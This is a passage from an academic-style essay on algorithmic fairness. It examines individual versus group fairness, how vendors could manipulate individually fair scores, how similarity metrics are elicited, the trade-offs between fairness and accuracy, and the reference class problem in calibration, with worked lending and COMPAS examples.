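Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness partly because a vendor can manipulate group statistics. Räz proves that a vendor can also manipulate individually fair scores to hurt a group. The Lipschitz condition limits how far apart two people's scores may be, so it allows any change that never widens a gap, even if the change lowers some people's scores much more than others'.

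The first method is a local contraction. The vendor picks a band of scores in which the targeted group is over-represented and moves everyone in the band to its lower end. To avoid opening a gap above the band, it lowers all higher scores by the width of the band. In the following example, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.5, each group has 100 people, and the lender approves each person with a probability equal to their score.

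| Score before | Score after | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 0 |
| **Expected approvals before** | | 45 | 45 |
| **Expected approvals after** | | 37 | 41 |

No two people's scores are further apart than before, so if the old scores were individually fair, the new ones are too. The groups began with equal expected approvals, but group A now has four fewer expected approvals than group B.

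The second method, folding, reverses the order of scores within a band. If the band runs from 0.5 to 0.6, a score of x within it becomes 1 − x. Someone at 0.58 drops to 0.42 and someone at 0.52 drops to 0.48, so the weaker candidate is now ahead. Scores above the band fall by 0.2 and scores below it stay the same. Again, no gap between two people's scores grows. Folding reverses the order of 780 pairs if a group has 40 members with different scores in the band, and 45 pairs if it has ten. Räz connects this to the self-fulfilling prophecy, since a group's weaker candidates end up ahead of its stronger ones.

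Both methods work only if one group is over-represented in a band, and they also hurt everyone else in or above that band. Comparing average scores by group would reveal the contraction in the table. Contractions can also happen innocently, for example when an institution rounds scores into risk bands. They are hard to spot because they never put a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one.

A vendor who controls the metric could make every possible rule pass without using either method. It could describe people in enough detail to tell everyone apart, then set the distance between any two people to 1. This would work because total variation distance can't exceed 1.

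### A public metric, and a partial one

The main reply to worries about the metric is Dwork and colleagues' proposal to keep it public and open to revision. If a lender had to publish a metric that put every two people at a distance of 1, people would see at once that it placed no limit on the scores. Publication wouldn't expose a contraction or a fold, because those change the scores, not the metric. It also wouldn't correct a bias that most of the public shares.

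A designer may also need much less than a full metric. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) argues that it is very hard, perhaps impossible, for people to give precise distances. Its method instead uses yes-or-no judgements of whether the two people in each sampled pair deserve similar treatment. When people come from groups that are hard to compare, judges rank each group separately, and the method links people at the same level in different rankings. For example, researchers in programming languages usually have fewer citations than researchers in machine learning, so the method might match the top tenth of one field with the top tenth of the other. This avoids comparing citation counts across fields, but it relies on the moral judgement that the top tenths are equally deserving.

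Partial judgements can also limit the score gap between people whom nobody compared. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) treats each judgement as a link between two people that sets a maximum gap between their scores. If Ann and Ben may differ by 0.05 and Ben and Cal by 0.05, then Ann and Cal can't differ by more than 0.10. If no chain of links connects two people, nothing limits the gap between their scores. For example, if judges compare people only within their own community, a system could give everyone in one community 0 and everyone in the other 1.

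Shah's work also offers the option of satisfying all of Eva's disagreeing metrics. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Under one metric, the first two scores may differ by at most 1/6, and so may the last two. Under another, the same limit applies to the middle two. A designer can meet either metric without moving any score by more than 1/12. To meet both, the designer must move at least one score by 1/4 or more, three times as much. Scores of 1/4, 5/12, 7/12 and 3/4 keep the largest move to 1/4.

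In the worst case, satisfying every candidate metric for n people requires n − 1 times as much movement in the scores as satisfying the single metric that requires the most, though no score has to move by more than 0.5. The factor is smaller if none of the metrics requires very small gaps between people's scores. For example, it can't exceed 9 if every permitted gap is at least 0.1. So a lender with several plausible metrics can play safe by satisfying all of them, but its scores may become much less useful. Collecting more judgements may be a better choice if they could rule out some of the metrics.

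### Whether cohort tests avoid the problem

Eva and Fleisher both think group tests avoid these objections. Eva's base rate tracking requires only the groups' base rates, which an auditor can calculate without asking judges or training a second algorithm. Fleisher adds that a group test requires the auditor to know only which group each person belongs to. He accepts that this can be difficult to determine, since race is a social category and people belong to several groups at once.

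But someone still has to choose which groups to compare. The job advertisement that reached no new mothers would pass a comparison of men and women, and only an auditor who thought to check new mothers as a separate group would notice the problem.

Someone also has to choose the outcome. Suppose police rearrest 40% of one group and 30% of another within two years, but 10% of each group for a violent offence. A risk tool with average scores of 0.4 and 0.3 passes base rate tracking if the outcome is any new arrest. It fails if the outcome is a violent offence, because the groups' base rates are then equal. Counting arrests can't show which outcome a judge should care about. Similarly, a college that measures "success" by graduation has already decided how much charity work and science prizes matter, so choosing an outcome involves the same value judgments that made Bridget and Claire hard to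 compare.

Cohort tests also need moral judgements, but far fewer. An auditor might choose six groups and one outcome, and the law often lists the groups, whereas a similarity metric has to cover every pair of people. That makes the judgements behind a cohort test easier to publish and dispute, but it also means the test does not assess most comparisons between two people.

### Asking people to compare pairs

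Christina Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) was an early attempt to build a metric from a human judge's answers. It relies mostly on comparisons, such as whether Ann is more like Ben or Cal, because people find them easier than putting a number on a distance. The judge gives numerical distances for only a few pairs.

The method builds submetrics, which are approximations designed not to overstate distances by more than a small margin. An underestimate is safe because a system that keeps differences in treatment within the smaller distance also keeps them within the true one. Suppose a judge places Ben at a distance of 0.3 from a chosen reference person and Cal at 0.5. Ben and Cal must then be at least 0.2 apart, so a system may treat them up to 0.2 differently without the judge having to compare them directly. Adding more reference people can only raise this lower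 limit.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, train a classifier directly on people's judgements, without a similarity metric. A person compares two files and can say that both people should get the same treatment, that one should do at least as well as the other, or that there is no constraint. The second answer puts the two people in order, which the Lipschitz condition does not, so it could catch a classifier that puts a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one.

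Jung and colleagues tried a simpler version with 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of COMPAS defendants, without learning who had reoffended, and marked the pairs they thought deserved equal predictions. Together the students marked 1,432 pairs. The researchers then trained a separate model for each student to match that student's choices as closely as possible.

The students' choices affected accuracy very differently. With no constraints, the best model was wrong about 32% of defendants. When the two predictions for each marked pair had to be identical, some students' constraints raised the error rate to as much as 50%, no better than guessing. Jung and colleagues also tried letting the predictions for a marked pair differ by up to 0.3. Students who marked more pairs then tended to cause more errors, but error rates still varied by nearly eight percentage points among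 those who marked about 16. When the researchers combined all the students' constraints, roughly a quarter of the constraints accounted for all the loss of accuracy. A designer might therefore be able to respect most of a panel's judgements with little loss of accuracy and concentrate on the rest. But the rest could be the judgements that matter most, since a constraint reduces accuracy when it conflicts with predictions based on the data.

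The students had no personal stake in COMPAS, and Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions from the students' answers. In more recent COMPAS studies, Shah asked separately which defendants are similar and how far apart the scores of similar defendants may be.

For the first question, ten people judged 500 pairs of black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from cards that left out race. Their agreement was 0.55 for the black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Shah fitted a metric for each population to the majority's answers. For the second question, 30 black and 30 white respondents each looked at 200 pairs that were similar under the fitted metrics and said whether the gap between the two risk scores was acceptable.

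The typical black respondent had a 50% chance of accepting a gap of 0.039, and the typical white respondent a gap of 0.063. A stricter measure was the largest gap below which a respondent accepted at least 90% of pairs. Its medians were 0.035 for black respondents and 0.060 for white respondents. The confidence interval for that difference ran from −0.035 to 0.075, so the study can't show whether the two populations disagree. Differences within each panel were larger than the difference between the panels. On the stricter measure, the middle half of white respondents had limits from 0.035 to 0.178.

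Shah also trained models with different limits. Tightening the limits from 0.10 for both populations to 0.039 and 0.063 reduced the share of similar pairs in violation from 22% to 3%, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.2%. (The metrics in this test used partly different information from the cards, so the violation rates don't directly reflect what the judges thought.) Low violation rates are less reassuring, though, because Shah could also eliminate violations without changing the decisions a court would make with a cutoff of 0.5. Moving all the scores of the model with the 22% violation rate towards 0.5 shrank every gap by 90% and removed the violations, but left every defendant on the same side of the cutoff.

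### Simulated judges and text similarity

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn a metric from comparisons alone and allow for mistakes, whereas Ilvento's method needed correct answers to its comparisons. They assume that a judge who is asked whether person i is more like j or k answers "j" with probability

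exp(d(i, k)²) / (exp(d(i, j)²) + exp(d(i, k)²)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to describe noisy choices between two options. If the squared distances to j and k are 1 and 2, the judge picks j, the closer person, about 73% of the time. The distance is a weighted combination of differences in people's recorded features. The algorithm makes a rough first estimate of the weights, then adjusts them step by step to make the observed answers more likely. Olson and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people grows.

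They tested the method on artificial data and on real records about employment, credit card default and diabetes. The researchers drew a "true" metric at random and simulated the answers from it, without asking any people. Classifiers trained to be fair under the learned metric were almost equally fair under the true one, differing by less than 1% on the fairness measure used. For the 120 people in the artificial data, they simulated about 840,000 answers. A human judge taking ten seconds per answer would need more than 2,300 hours, so a practical version would have to work with far fewer answers.

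The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a metric when one exists. It treats a judge's mistakes as random noise around a single correct answer, the assumption Fleisher rejects. If every judge had the same bias, the method would accurately learn the biased metric.

In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) told a language model to give similar scores to similar cases. They took 1,273 questions from an American medical exam, used software to measure how similar the texts were, and paired each question with its closest match. The model then answered both questions in a pair together. One closely matched pair described women aged 43 and 48 who both developed liver damage after an appendectomy. Accuracy rose from 68% with ordinary single-question prompts to 84% with the pairs.

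This is a large gain in accuracy but weak evidence about fairness. Wang and colleagues didn't report how often similar questions got similar scores. The new prompt also included an instruction to pick out the decisive clinical facts, and conflicting answers went to a second review, so either change might explain some of the gain. Similar wording is a risky measure of whether two people are similar. Two patients' records may be identical except that one mentions a penicillin allergy, and a doctor should treat those patients differently.

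### Which definition people prefer

Another approach is to ask the public which definition of fairness is right. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, ran two online experiments comparing three definitions in the context of loan decisions. People tended to prefer "calibrated fairness", which here means dividing money in proportion to applicants' merit, not calibration within groups. The results also gave some support to affirmative action.

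All three definitions concerned individual applicants, so the experiments don't show whether people would rather test fairness between individuals or between groups. The result also isn't evidence against individual fairness, because a proportional split treats similar applicants similarly. If $50,000 were split between applicants with repayment chances of 0.61 and 0.59, they would get about $25,400 and $24,600.

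More recent work asks people to do more than choose between ready-made definitions. *EARN Fairness* (2024) sets out a process for explaining fairness metrics to the people affected, asking which they prefer and helping them negotiate a choice. *I think this is fair* (2025) examines how people affected by a system assess its fairness. Negotiation might give a metric some legitimacy that a poll alone can't, because a majority may be content with a rule that treats a minority badly.

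### What would make a metric usable

A usable metric would have to give similar results regardless of which panel it was built from. To test this, researchers could recruit two panels independently from the people a system affects, build a metric from each panel's answers, and apply both metrics to decisions that neither panel had seen. If the metrics flagged nearly the same decisions, the exact distances would matter less. If they disagreed mostly about pairs that differ in wealth or race, collecting more answers wouldn't help, because the panels would be disagreeing about what is fair. Both results remain possible, since Shah's judges agreed moderately and Jung and colleagues' students varied widely.

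Judges could give stable verdicts and still share a bias. To test for one, researchers could show some judges a pair of files and show others the same pair with one name changed to suggest a different race. If the second group rated the two people as less similar, the metric would contain the bias Fleisher describes. Shah left race off the cards, which keeps judges from reacting to it directly but also makes this test impossible.

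The metric would also have to flag decisions that people recognise as unfair, even after someone has squeezed or folded the scores. For COMPAS, that means testing who gets the high-risk label as well as how far apart the scores are. Jung and colleagues suggest prison inmates as a more relevant panel than undergraduates, and inmates would be well placed to say which of those labels they could accept.

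## Whether individual and cohort requirements can be met together

Even if a panel agreed on a similarity metric, a regulator might still want equal approval rates across demographic groups. A lender can always satisfy both requirements, but how much it has to give up depends on how differently the metric places the groups. If the groups are distributed similarly, any individually fair rule will approve them at nearly equal rates. Otherwise, the lender may have to ignore most of what it knows about its applicants.

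### How far apart a fair rule can put two groups

Dwork and colleagues worked out the largest gap that an individually fair rule can produce between two groups, S and T. The answer uses the earthmover distance, which is the least average distance that the members of S would have to move, under the similarity metric, for S to look exactly like T. (The name comes from the work of reshaping one pile of earth into another.) Write h(x, y) for the share of S that moves from x's position to y's. The earthmover distance is the smallest possible value of

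the sum over all x and y of h(x, y) × d(x, y),

where the shares leaving each position add up to the share of S that was there, and the shares arriving add up to the share of T that is there.

The theorem covers individual fairness measured by total variation. The largest gap in outcome rates that any fair rule can produce between S and T equals the earthmover distance between them. This holds for any number of outcomes, so it applies to a choice among 66 marketing categories as well as to a yes-or-no decision.

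Suppose half of S has a qualification of 0.2 and half has 0.4, while half of T has 0.4 and half has 0.6. The distance between two people is the difference in their qualifications. One way to turn S into T is to move everybody up by 0.2. Another is to move the half at 0.2 up by 0.4 and leave the rest in place. Both move people by an average of 0.2, and no smaller average is possible because T's average qualification is 0.2 higher than S's. So no individually fair rule can put the groups' approval rates more than 20 percentage points apart. A rule that approves each person with a probability equal to her qualification reaches this limit, approving 30% of S and 50% of T on average.

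No fair rule can exceed the limit. If each member of S is paired with a member of T so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, that average is the limit. A fair rule gives the two people in a pair chances that differ by at most the distance between them, so the groups' average chances differ by at most the limit. Dwork and colleagues used the duality theory of linear programs to prove the harder result that some fair rule always reaches the limit.

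That second half requires the metric to obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance between two people is never longer than a route through a third. Otherwise a chain of close pairs could force two people's approval chances closer together than their own distance requires. Distances must also be no greater than 1, because two approval chances can't differ by more than 1.

An auditor with a metric could use the theorem before anyone has built a system. If the earthmover distance between two groups is 0.03, every individually fair rule will keep their rates within three percentage points of each other. If the distance is 0.5, individual fairness only guarantees that the rates will be within 50 points, although a particular fair rule may still give the groups equal rates.

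### What is impossible and what is only costly

Individual fairness and statistical parity can always be met together, because giving everyone the same chance satisfies both. In the worked case, though, no rule that meets both can favour people with a qualification of 0.6 over people with a qualification of 0.2. Half of each group is at 0.4, and these people must all have the same chance, because the distance between them is 0. The groups' rates can then be equal only if the other half of S, at 0.2, has the same chance as the other half of T, at 0.6.

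Suppose each group has 100 people, the qualifications are true chances of repaying, and the lender can fund 100 loans. The best individually fair rule approves people with qualifications of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at rates of 30%, 50% and 70% respectively, and the lender can expect 44 of the 100 loans to be repaid. The lender can expect only 40 to be repaid under any individually fair rule that also has equal rates for the two groups, the same as under a plain lottery.

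The lender can also narrow the gap between the groups' approval rates without closing it. Each five-point reduction in the gap means one fewer repaid loan. Approval rates of 44.4% and 55.6% would just meet the four-fifths ratio from American employment guidelines, and about 42 loans would be repaid. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), which presents the two kinds of fairness as complementary, includes a similar tolerance in its definition of group fairness.

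In their 2026 review, Benítez-Peña and colleagues call individual and cohort-based fairness "mathematically incompatible except in trivial cases". They consider a lender that adjusts a finished model's scores just enough to make them independent of group. If the original scores differed by group, the adjustment must also depend on group, so two people from different groups with the same features and original score get different results.

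This argument shows that the smallest adjustment breaks individual fairness, but not that every adjustment does. In the worked case, chances of 40% at 0.2, 60% at 0.4 and 40% at 0.6 would pass both tests, though nobody would want such a rule. The argument also assumes that group membership does not affect how similar two people are, which defenders of affirmative action dispute.

In *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) ask the narrower question of whether the most accurate predictor that satisfies statistical parity is also individually fair. They prove sufficient conditions for this. When the predictor isn't individually fair, they allow some disparity between the groups to improve accuracy, and check whether the relaxed predictor is individually fair.

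The information a system may use about people also affects the conflict. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on choosing which data to collect, calls this information the context. If two people with the same context always get the same decision, any disparity between groups is limited by how much the groups' contexts differ. With no context, everyone gets the same decision, so there is no disparity between groups. Adding a variable such as income allows finer comparisons between people, but it also lets any income gap between the groups affect decisions.

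### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues didn't think a designer should always accept the gap that individual fairness allows. Suppose a population has 100 people in S and 900 in T. The metric splits them into a low-credit cluster and a high-credit cluster that are far apart, and the low-credit cluster contains 90 people from each group. A lender can show this cluster a deliberately hostile advertisement and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition, since it treats everyone in the cluster alike. The advertisement would drive away 90% of S and only 10% of T.

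Individual fairness alone can allow groups to receive an outcome at different rates. Requiring equal rates as well would prevent this, but would push a lender towards showing everybody the same thing. "Fairness Through Awareness" therefore proposes imposing parity between groups and keeping the Lipschitz condition only within each group. It relaxes the condition between groups because preferential treatment already means treating them differently, and because information for comparing people across groups may be less reliable than information for comparing people within a group.

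The method has two steps:

1. Match each member of S to a lottery over the members of T, so that S as a whole is spread evenly over T. The average distance should be as small as possible, and similar members of S must get similar lotteries.
2. Find the best individually fair rule for T alone, using a loss function that also counts the lender's losses on the members of S matched to each person. Each member of S then gets the treatment of a member of T drawn from her lottery.

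In the worked case, suppose the rule for T approves people at 0.4 with a 40% chance and people at 0.6 with a 60% chance. The first step could match people in S at 0.2 to T's lower half 60% of the time and to its upper half 40% of the time, and do the reverse for people in S at 0.4. People in S would then have a 48% chance of approval at 0.2 and a 52% chance at 0.4, so both groups would have an approval rate of 50%. The first step can't separate people in S any further, because the matching probabilities at 0.2 and 0.4 may differ by only 0.2.

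The alternative is to adjust the metric so that individual fairness itself produces parity. Dwork and colleagues link this to the view that the original metric misses potential that people couldn't develop because they had less access to resources. They note that some college admissions offices already add points to the SAT scores of students from disadvantaged groups. In this example, the designer would add 0.2 to every qualification in S, so that someone in S at 0.2 counts as equal to someone in T at 0.4. The earthmover distance then falls to 0, and every rule that is fair under the new metric gives the groups equal rates.

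The table compares four ways of making the 100 loans.

| Rule | S at 0.2 | S at 0.4 | T at 0.4 | T at 0.6 | Rates for S and T | Expected repaid loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually fair, original metric | 30% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 40% and 60% | 44 |
| Individually fair, adjusted metric | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 50% and 50% | 42 |
| Two-step method | 48% | 52% | 40% | 60% | 50% and 50% | 41.2 |
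| Same chance for everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% and 50% | 40 |

Relaxing the condition between groups restores up to half of the loans that parity would otherwise eliminate. This disadvantages people in T at 0.4, who have a 40% chance of a loan, while equally qualified people in S have a 52% or 60% chance. Under the two-step method, the average breach of the condition between groups can't exceed the average distance between matched people, which is 0.2 here.

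Dwork and colleagues argue that keeping the matches short also protects S against a vendor who deliberately picks its weaker members. That protection is limited here. Swapping the two lotteries leaves the average distance at 0.2, so a solver could equally return a match that gives people in S at 0.2 a 52% chance and people at 0.4 a 48% chance. The condition within S keeps this reversal small but doesn't prevent it.

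### Whether the conflict is only apparent

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of test do not rest on opposed principles. He imagines an employer that adjusts its hiring model so that women get as many interviews as men. A rejected man objects that women with similar qualifications got interviews. Binns thinks the man and the employer disagree about why the men's and women's applications differed, rather than about whether fairness applies to individuals or groups.

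If differences between groups come from people's own choices, Binns pairs an unadjusted similarity metric with calibration, since both allow groups to have different results. If they come from unjust structures, he pairs an adjusted metric with statistical parity. For example, a college might decide that discrimination lowers one group's SAT scores by 100 points on average. It could then treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other, or aim for equal admission rates. Individual and cohort requirements appear to conflict when an unadjusted metric is compared with statistical parity, because the two rest on opposite assumptions about the cause of the differences. Requirements of the same kind can also conflict, as calibration and equal error rates, both cohort requirements, did in the COMPAS dispute.

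The worked case mostly supports Binns. Someone who attributes the whole gap between S and T to injustice would add 0.2 to everyone in S, and the second rule in the table then satisfies both the adjusted metric and statistical parity. Someone who thinks the gap is benign would keep the original metric and give people scores equal to their qualifications, and those scores are calibrated.

But the individual and cohort requirements are harder to reconcile if injustice explains only half of the gap. The designer would then add 0.1 to everyone in S, and a fair rule could still leave the groups' rates ten points apart. Statistical parity would require too large a correction, and calibration would require none. Binns could answer that neither test expresses the designer's actual view, but if a regulator had only those two tests, either one would still conflict with the metric.

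The two tests can give different results even though they share an assumption. As with base rate tracking, the group test doesn't detect a swap within one group. If people in S at 0.2 had a 60% chance and people at 0.4 had a 40% chance, statistical parity would still hold, but the adjusted metric would detect the swap.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021) take the other side in *Measurement and Fairness*. They call individual and group fairness "conflicting theoretical understandings" because a group test doesn't count harms to particular people. They see the debate as one about values, particularly how much individual experiences should matter, and argue that putting it in mathematical terms excludes the people affected. The swap supports their view that the debate is about values, since two people could agree completely about the causes of the gap between S and T and still disagree about whether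 the stronger members of S have a complaint.

### What the records say about ability

Binns builds on *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016), which separates the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the data used as proxies for them. A college may want to know an applicant's intelligence or grit, which it can't observe, so it uses test scores and surveys. Friedler et al. call the qualities the construct space and the data the observed space. A third space, the decision space, contains the outcomes.

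"On the (im)possibility of fairness" describes two assumptions about how data relates to people's true qualities. Under "what you see is what you get", people differ in the data about as much as they truly differ. Under "we're all equal", groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities, so any large difference between them in the data comes from the way society produced or recorded the data. Someone can also adopt the second assumption as a policy, deciding that differences outside people's control shouldn't count even if they are real.

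Each assumption supports a different method. Friedler and colleagues proved that if the data are accurate, a rule that gives similar results to people with similar data will also give similar results to people who are truly similar. If the groups are truly equal, a rule that gives them similar outcomes will not discriminate between them, even when the data are biased. Either method can do harm if its assumption is wrong. Applying individual fairness to biased data preserves the bias, and giving equal outcomes to groups that truly differ disadvantages the abler group.

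The assumption also changes how many repaid loans the lender gives up to achieve parity. Suppose the lender's records understate the chances of everyone in S by 0.2, so that their true chances of repaying are 0.4 and 0.6. The lender can then expect 52 repaid loans from each of the first two rules in the table, so parity would not reduce the number. The first rule would be unfair, because it gives people in S lower chances of getting a loan than people in T who are just as likely to repay.

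Repayment records could help decide which assumption is right. If borrowers from S with a recorded 0.4 repay 60% of the time, the recorded figure is too low for them. But the recorded outcomes may be biased too. In one of Binns's examples, bank clerks have been more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, so women look like worse payers. Arrest records have the same weakness, as in the COMPAS dispute. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) notes that true reoffending is usually impossible to measure, so the data alone can't show whether two groups reoffend equally often.

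### Inequality between and within groups

A designer who can't satisfy every requirement needs some way to compare imperfect systems. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrow one from economists, who use the generalised entropy index to measure income inequality. First they give each person a benefit, b. It is 1 for someone who gets the outcome she deserves, 2 for someone who gets a good outcome undeservedly, and 0 for someone who deserves a good outcome and doesn't get it. If n people have an average benefit of μ, the version of the index they use in their experiments is

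(1/2n) × the sum over all people of [(b/μ)² − 1].

The index is 0 when everyone has the same benefit. It splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within groups. The between-group part is the value the index would have if each person's benefit were replaced with her group's average. The within-group part is the remainder.

Suppose a lender assesses five applicants from group A and five from group B, and its only mistake is to refuse one deserving applicant in B. Nine people have a benefit of 1 and one has 0, so the average is 0.9 and the index is about 0.0556. Of this, 0.0062 comes from the difference between the group averages, 1 and 0.8, and 0.0494 comes from differences within the groups. The lender could remove the part between groups by also approving an undeserving applicant in B. Both groups would then average 1, but the index would rise to 0.1.

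Speicher and colleagues proved that this can happen more generally. If the system with the lowest overall inequality index doesn't also have the lowest between-group inequality, then minimising only between-group inequality raises within-group inequality enough to make the total worse. They also showed that dividing people more finely, for example by race and gender instead of race alone, never reduces between-group inequality and can increase it. When each person is a group of one, all the inequality is between groups.

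This idea of individual fairness differs from the Lipschitz condition. It needs no similarity metric, and it counts refusing every deserving applicant as unfair if others get what they deserve. But it treats the outcomes in the data as what people deserved, so biased records would distort it too.

### Measured trade-offs

Speicher and colleagues tested existing fairness methods on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict which of 44,434 people earn more than $50,000 a year, and on a set of 5,786 COMPAS defendants. The methods removed inequality between groups, but this could be a small fraction of total inequality. Inequality within groups sometimes rose so much that total inequality was higher than in a system trained without these methods. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) reports a similar result from Zhou, who found that using a tool to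 remove disparate impact in Adult reduced individual fairness.

More recent results are less discouraging. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, link people in a network and move each person's score towards the scores of those she is linked to. They measure individual fairness by inconsistency, the average difference between a person's score and the mean score of her five nearest neighbours, and group fairness by the gap in rates between two groups.

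On German Credit, a set of 1,000 people labelled by credit risk, they could give up 2% of accuracy and improve both measures by 33%. For the same loss of accuracy, they could have cut the gap between age groups alone by nearly 50%. Averaged over German Credit, COMPAS and Adult, linking each person to her nearest neighbours had these effects compared with ordinary logistic regression:

- Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points.
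- The gap between groups fell by 13.2 points.
- Inconsistency fell by 4.5 points.

The method was designed for individual fairness, but it also narrowed the gap between groups considerably. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues explain that people's nearest neighbours often came from the other group, so smoothing scores between neighbours also smoothed them between groups. This fits the earthmover theorem, which implies that an individually fair rule can't treat two groups very differently if they overlap heavily under the metric. In their simulated data, where the outcome depended on a feature tied to group membership, the same method improved consistency but didn't narrow the gap. Adding links meant to equalise the groups didn't reliably help either. On the three real datasets, the combined network left the gap about a point wider than logistic regression did, a difference well within the variation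 between runs.

These measures can also make a system look fairer than it is. Consistency improves if all the scores move closer together, as in Shah's COMPAS models. Ordinary distance between data records is also a crude measure of how similar two people are.

The evidence is also narrow. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found that most methods for handling both kinds of fairness had been tested on the Adult, COMPAS or German Credit datasets, each appearing in about 20% of the studies. Only 56% of the methods had public code, and only one study systematically compared fairness, accuracy and computing requirements. Some researchers doubt that a trade-off is inevitable. Proponents of "accurate fairness", for instance, want each person's treatment to match the true outcome, and suggest that biased data causes some of the measured conflicts.

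Most of the methods also need data on every person's group during training. Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out that organisations rarely have this information, particularly in regulated industries, so a lender may be unable to use the methods that would reduce its trade-off.

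## What a cohort's record shows about one member

Even a lender that knows every applicant's group has to decide what to infer about one applicant from a group's record. A score of 0.7 can be accurate for the people who get it, taken together, but each of them also belongs to other cohorts, some with better records and some with worse.

### The reference class problem

Suppose 70 of 100 borrowers with a score of 0.7 repay. Of the 50 who have been in the same job for at least five years, 40 repay (80%). Of the 40 who are self-employed, 22 repay (55%). Nadia is one of ten borrowers in both cohorts, and she wants to know her own chance of repaying. The estimate is 70% based on her score alone, 80% based on her score and years in the job, and 55% based on her score and self-employment.

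These figures reveal nothing about the record of the ten people who share both features with her. All ten might have repaid, or none, and the totals would be the same. (If none did, then all 40 of the other long-serving workers repaid, along with 22 of the other 30 self-employed borrowers and 8 of the remaining 20.)

The lender could look up the ten directly, but ten people are too few for a precise estimate. If seven of them repaid, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Roth and Tolbert (2025) describe the trade-off in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*. A cohort of people identical to Nadia in every way would be empty, so the lender has to include people who differ from her, and the estimate depends on how the lender loosens the match.

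Philosophers call this the reference class problem, a name that comes from Hans Reichenbach. He recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This rule excludes the ten, but it doesn't determine whether to use the long-serving workers or the self-employed, since neither cohort contains the other.

### Whether a calibrated score means the same for everyone

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration within groups doesn't guarantee that scores "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to, because everyone belongs to many groups. Defenders of calibration often say that it does. Hu's example is a risk tool that gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk, to equal numbers of people of eight kinds. The table shows how many of each kind turn out positive.

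| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |
| **All** | **92.5%** | **67.5%** |

Each of the first four rows averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% based on her race or her age, 67.5% based on her sex and 70% based on all three. The tool's calibration by race doesn't determine which of these figures is hers.

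Hu argues that calibration by race gives everyone's score the same meaning only if race is the right reference class for every person scored. If it were, no further fact about Emily, such as a disability, could change a reasonable estimate of her risk, which is very hard to believe. Anyone who had a method for finding each person's right class could look up the rate in that class and wouldn't need calibration to reassure them.

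A designer could calibrate the score within every group only if the score made no mistakes. The 30 borrowers who defaulted with a score of 0.7 are themselves a group, and none of them repaid. A defender can fairly say that nobody would demand calibration within a group that can be identified only after the outcomes are known, but Emily's case doesn't depend on such a contrived group.

Hu thinks philosophers have missed the problem because their examples leave it out. In Hedden's example, each person with a coin belongs to one of two rooms and to no other group, so there is no question of which group counts. Hu makes the same complaint about Eva's base rate tracking. Equal default rates among black and white applicants show how to treat a particular applicant only if race is the right class for judging her.

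Defenders of calibration can reply more modestly that it concerns averages. If we draw one black person and one white person at random from those who scored 8, each has an 80% chance of being positive. Hu calls this "cold comfort" to the people being scored. Hedden makes the stronger claim that miscalibration treats people differently because of their group. Hu answers that an algorithm that combines many features doesn't score Emily as a woman or as a white person, so no statistic alone can show which of her group memberships explains an error.

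Hu undervalues the modest reply. Calibration by race doesn't establish Emily's risk, but it means that a judge who knows only her score and race has no reason to read the score differently because she is white. If the scores were miscalibrated by race, the judge would have such a reason, and Pleiss and colleagues worried that judges would act on it.

A failed calibration test is also useful to a designer. In Hu's table, the gap between men and women shows that the score overstates women's risk by 12.5 points and understates men's by the same amount. A University of Toronto lecture page describes a similar pattern in the real COMPAS data, where women reoffend less often than men with the same score. Hu accepts that the argument may not persuade people who use calibration as a diagnostic in this way.

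Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, defends a much stronger view, that equal predictive values across demographic groups are the only formal test of procedural fairness. Predictive values are the shares of positive and negative predictions that turn out to be right. Hu's table is awkward for this view, because if a tool flagged everyone with an 8, its flags would be equally reliable across races and age groups but not between the sexes. The result of the test therefore depends on which groups someone chooses to compare. Höltgen and Williamson (2023), in *On the Richness of Calibration*, identify three choices about grouping in the design of a calibration measure, and a fourth about how to combine the groups' errors.

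### Checking many cohorts at once

If one grouping isn't enough to determine what a score means for Emily, an obvious response is to check many groupings. Computer scientists have developed several ways to do this.

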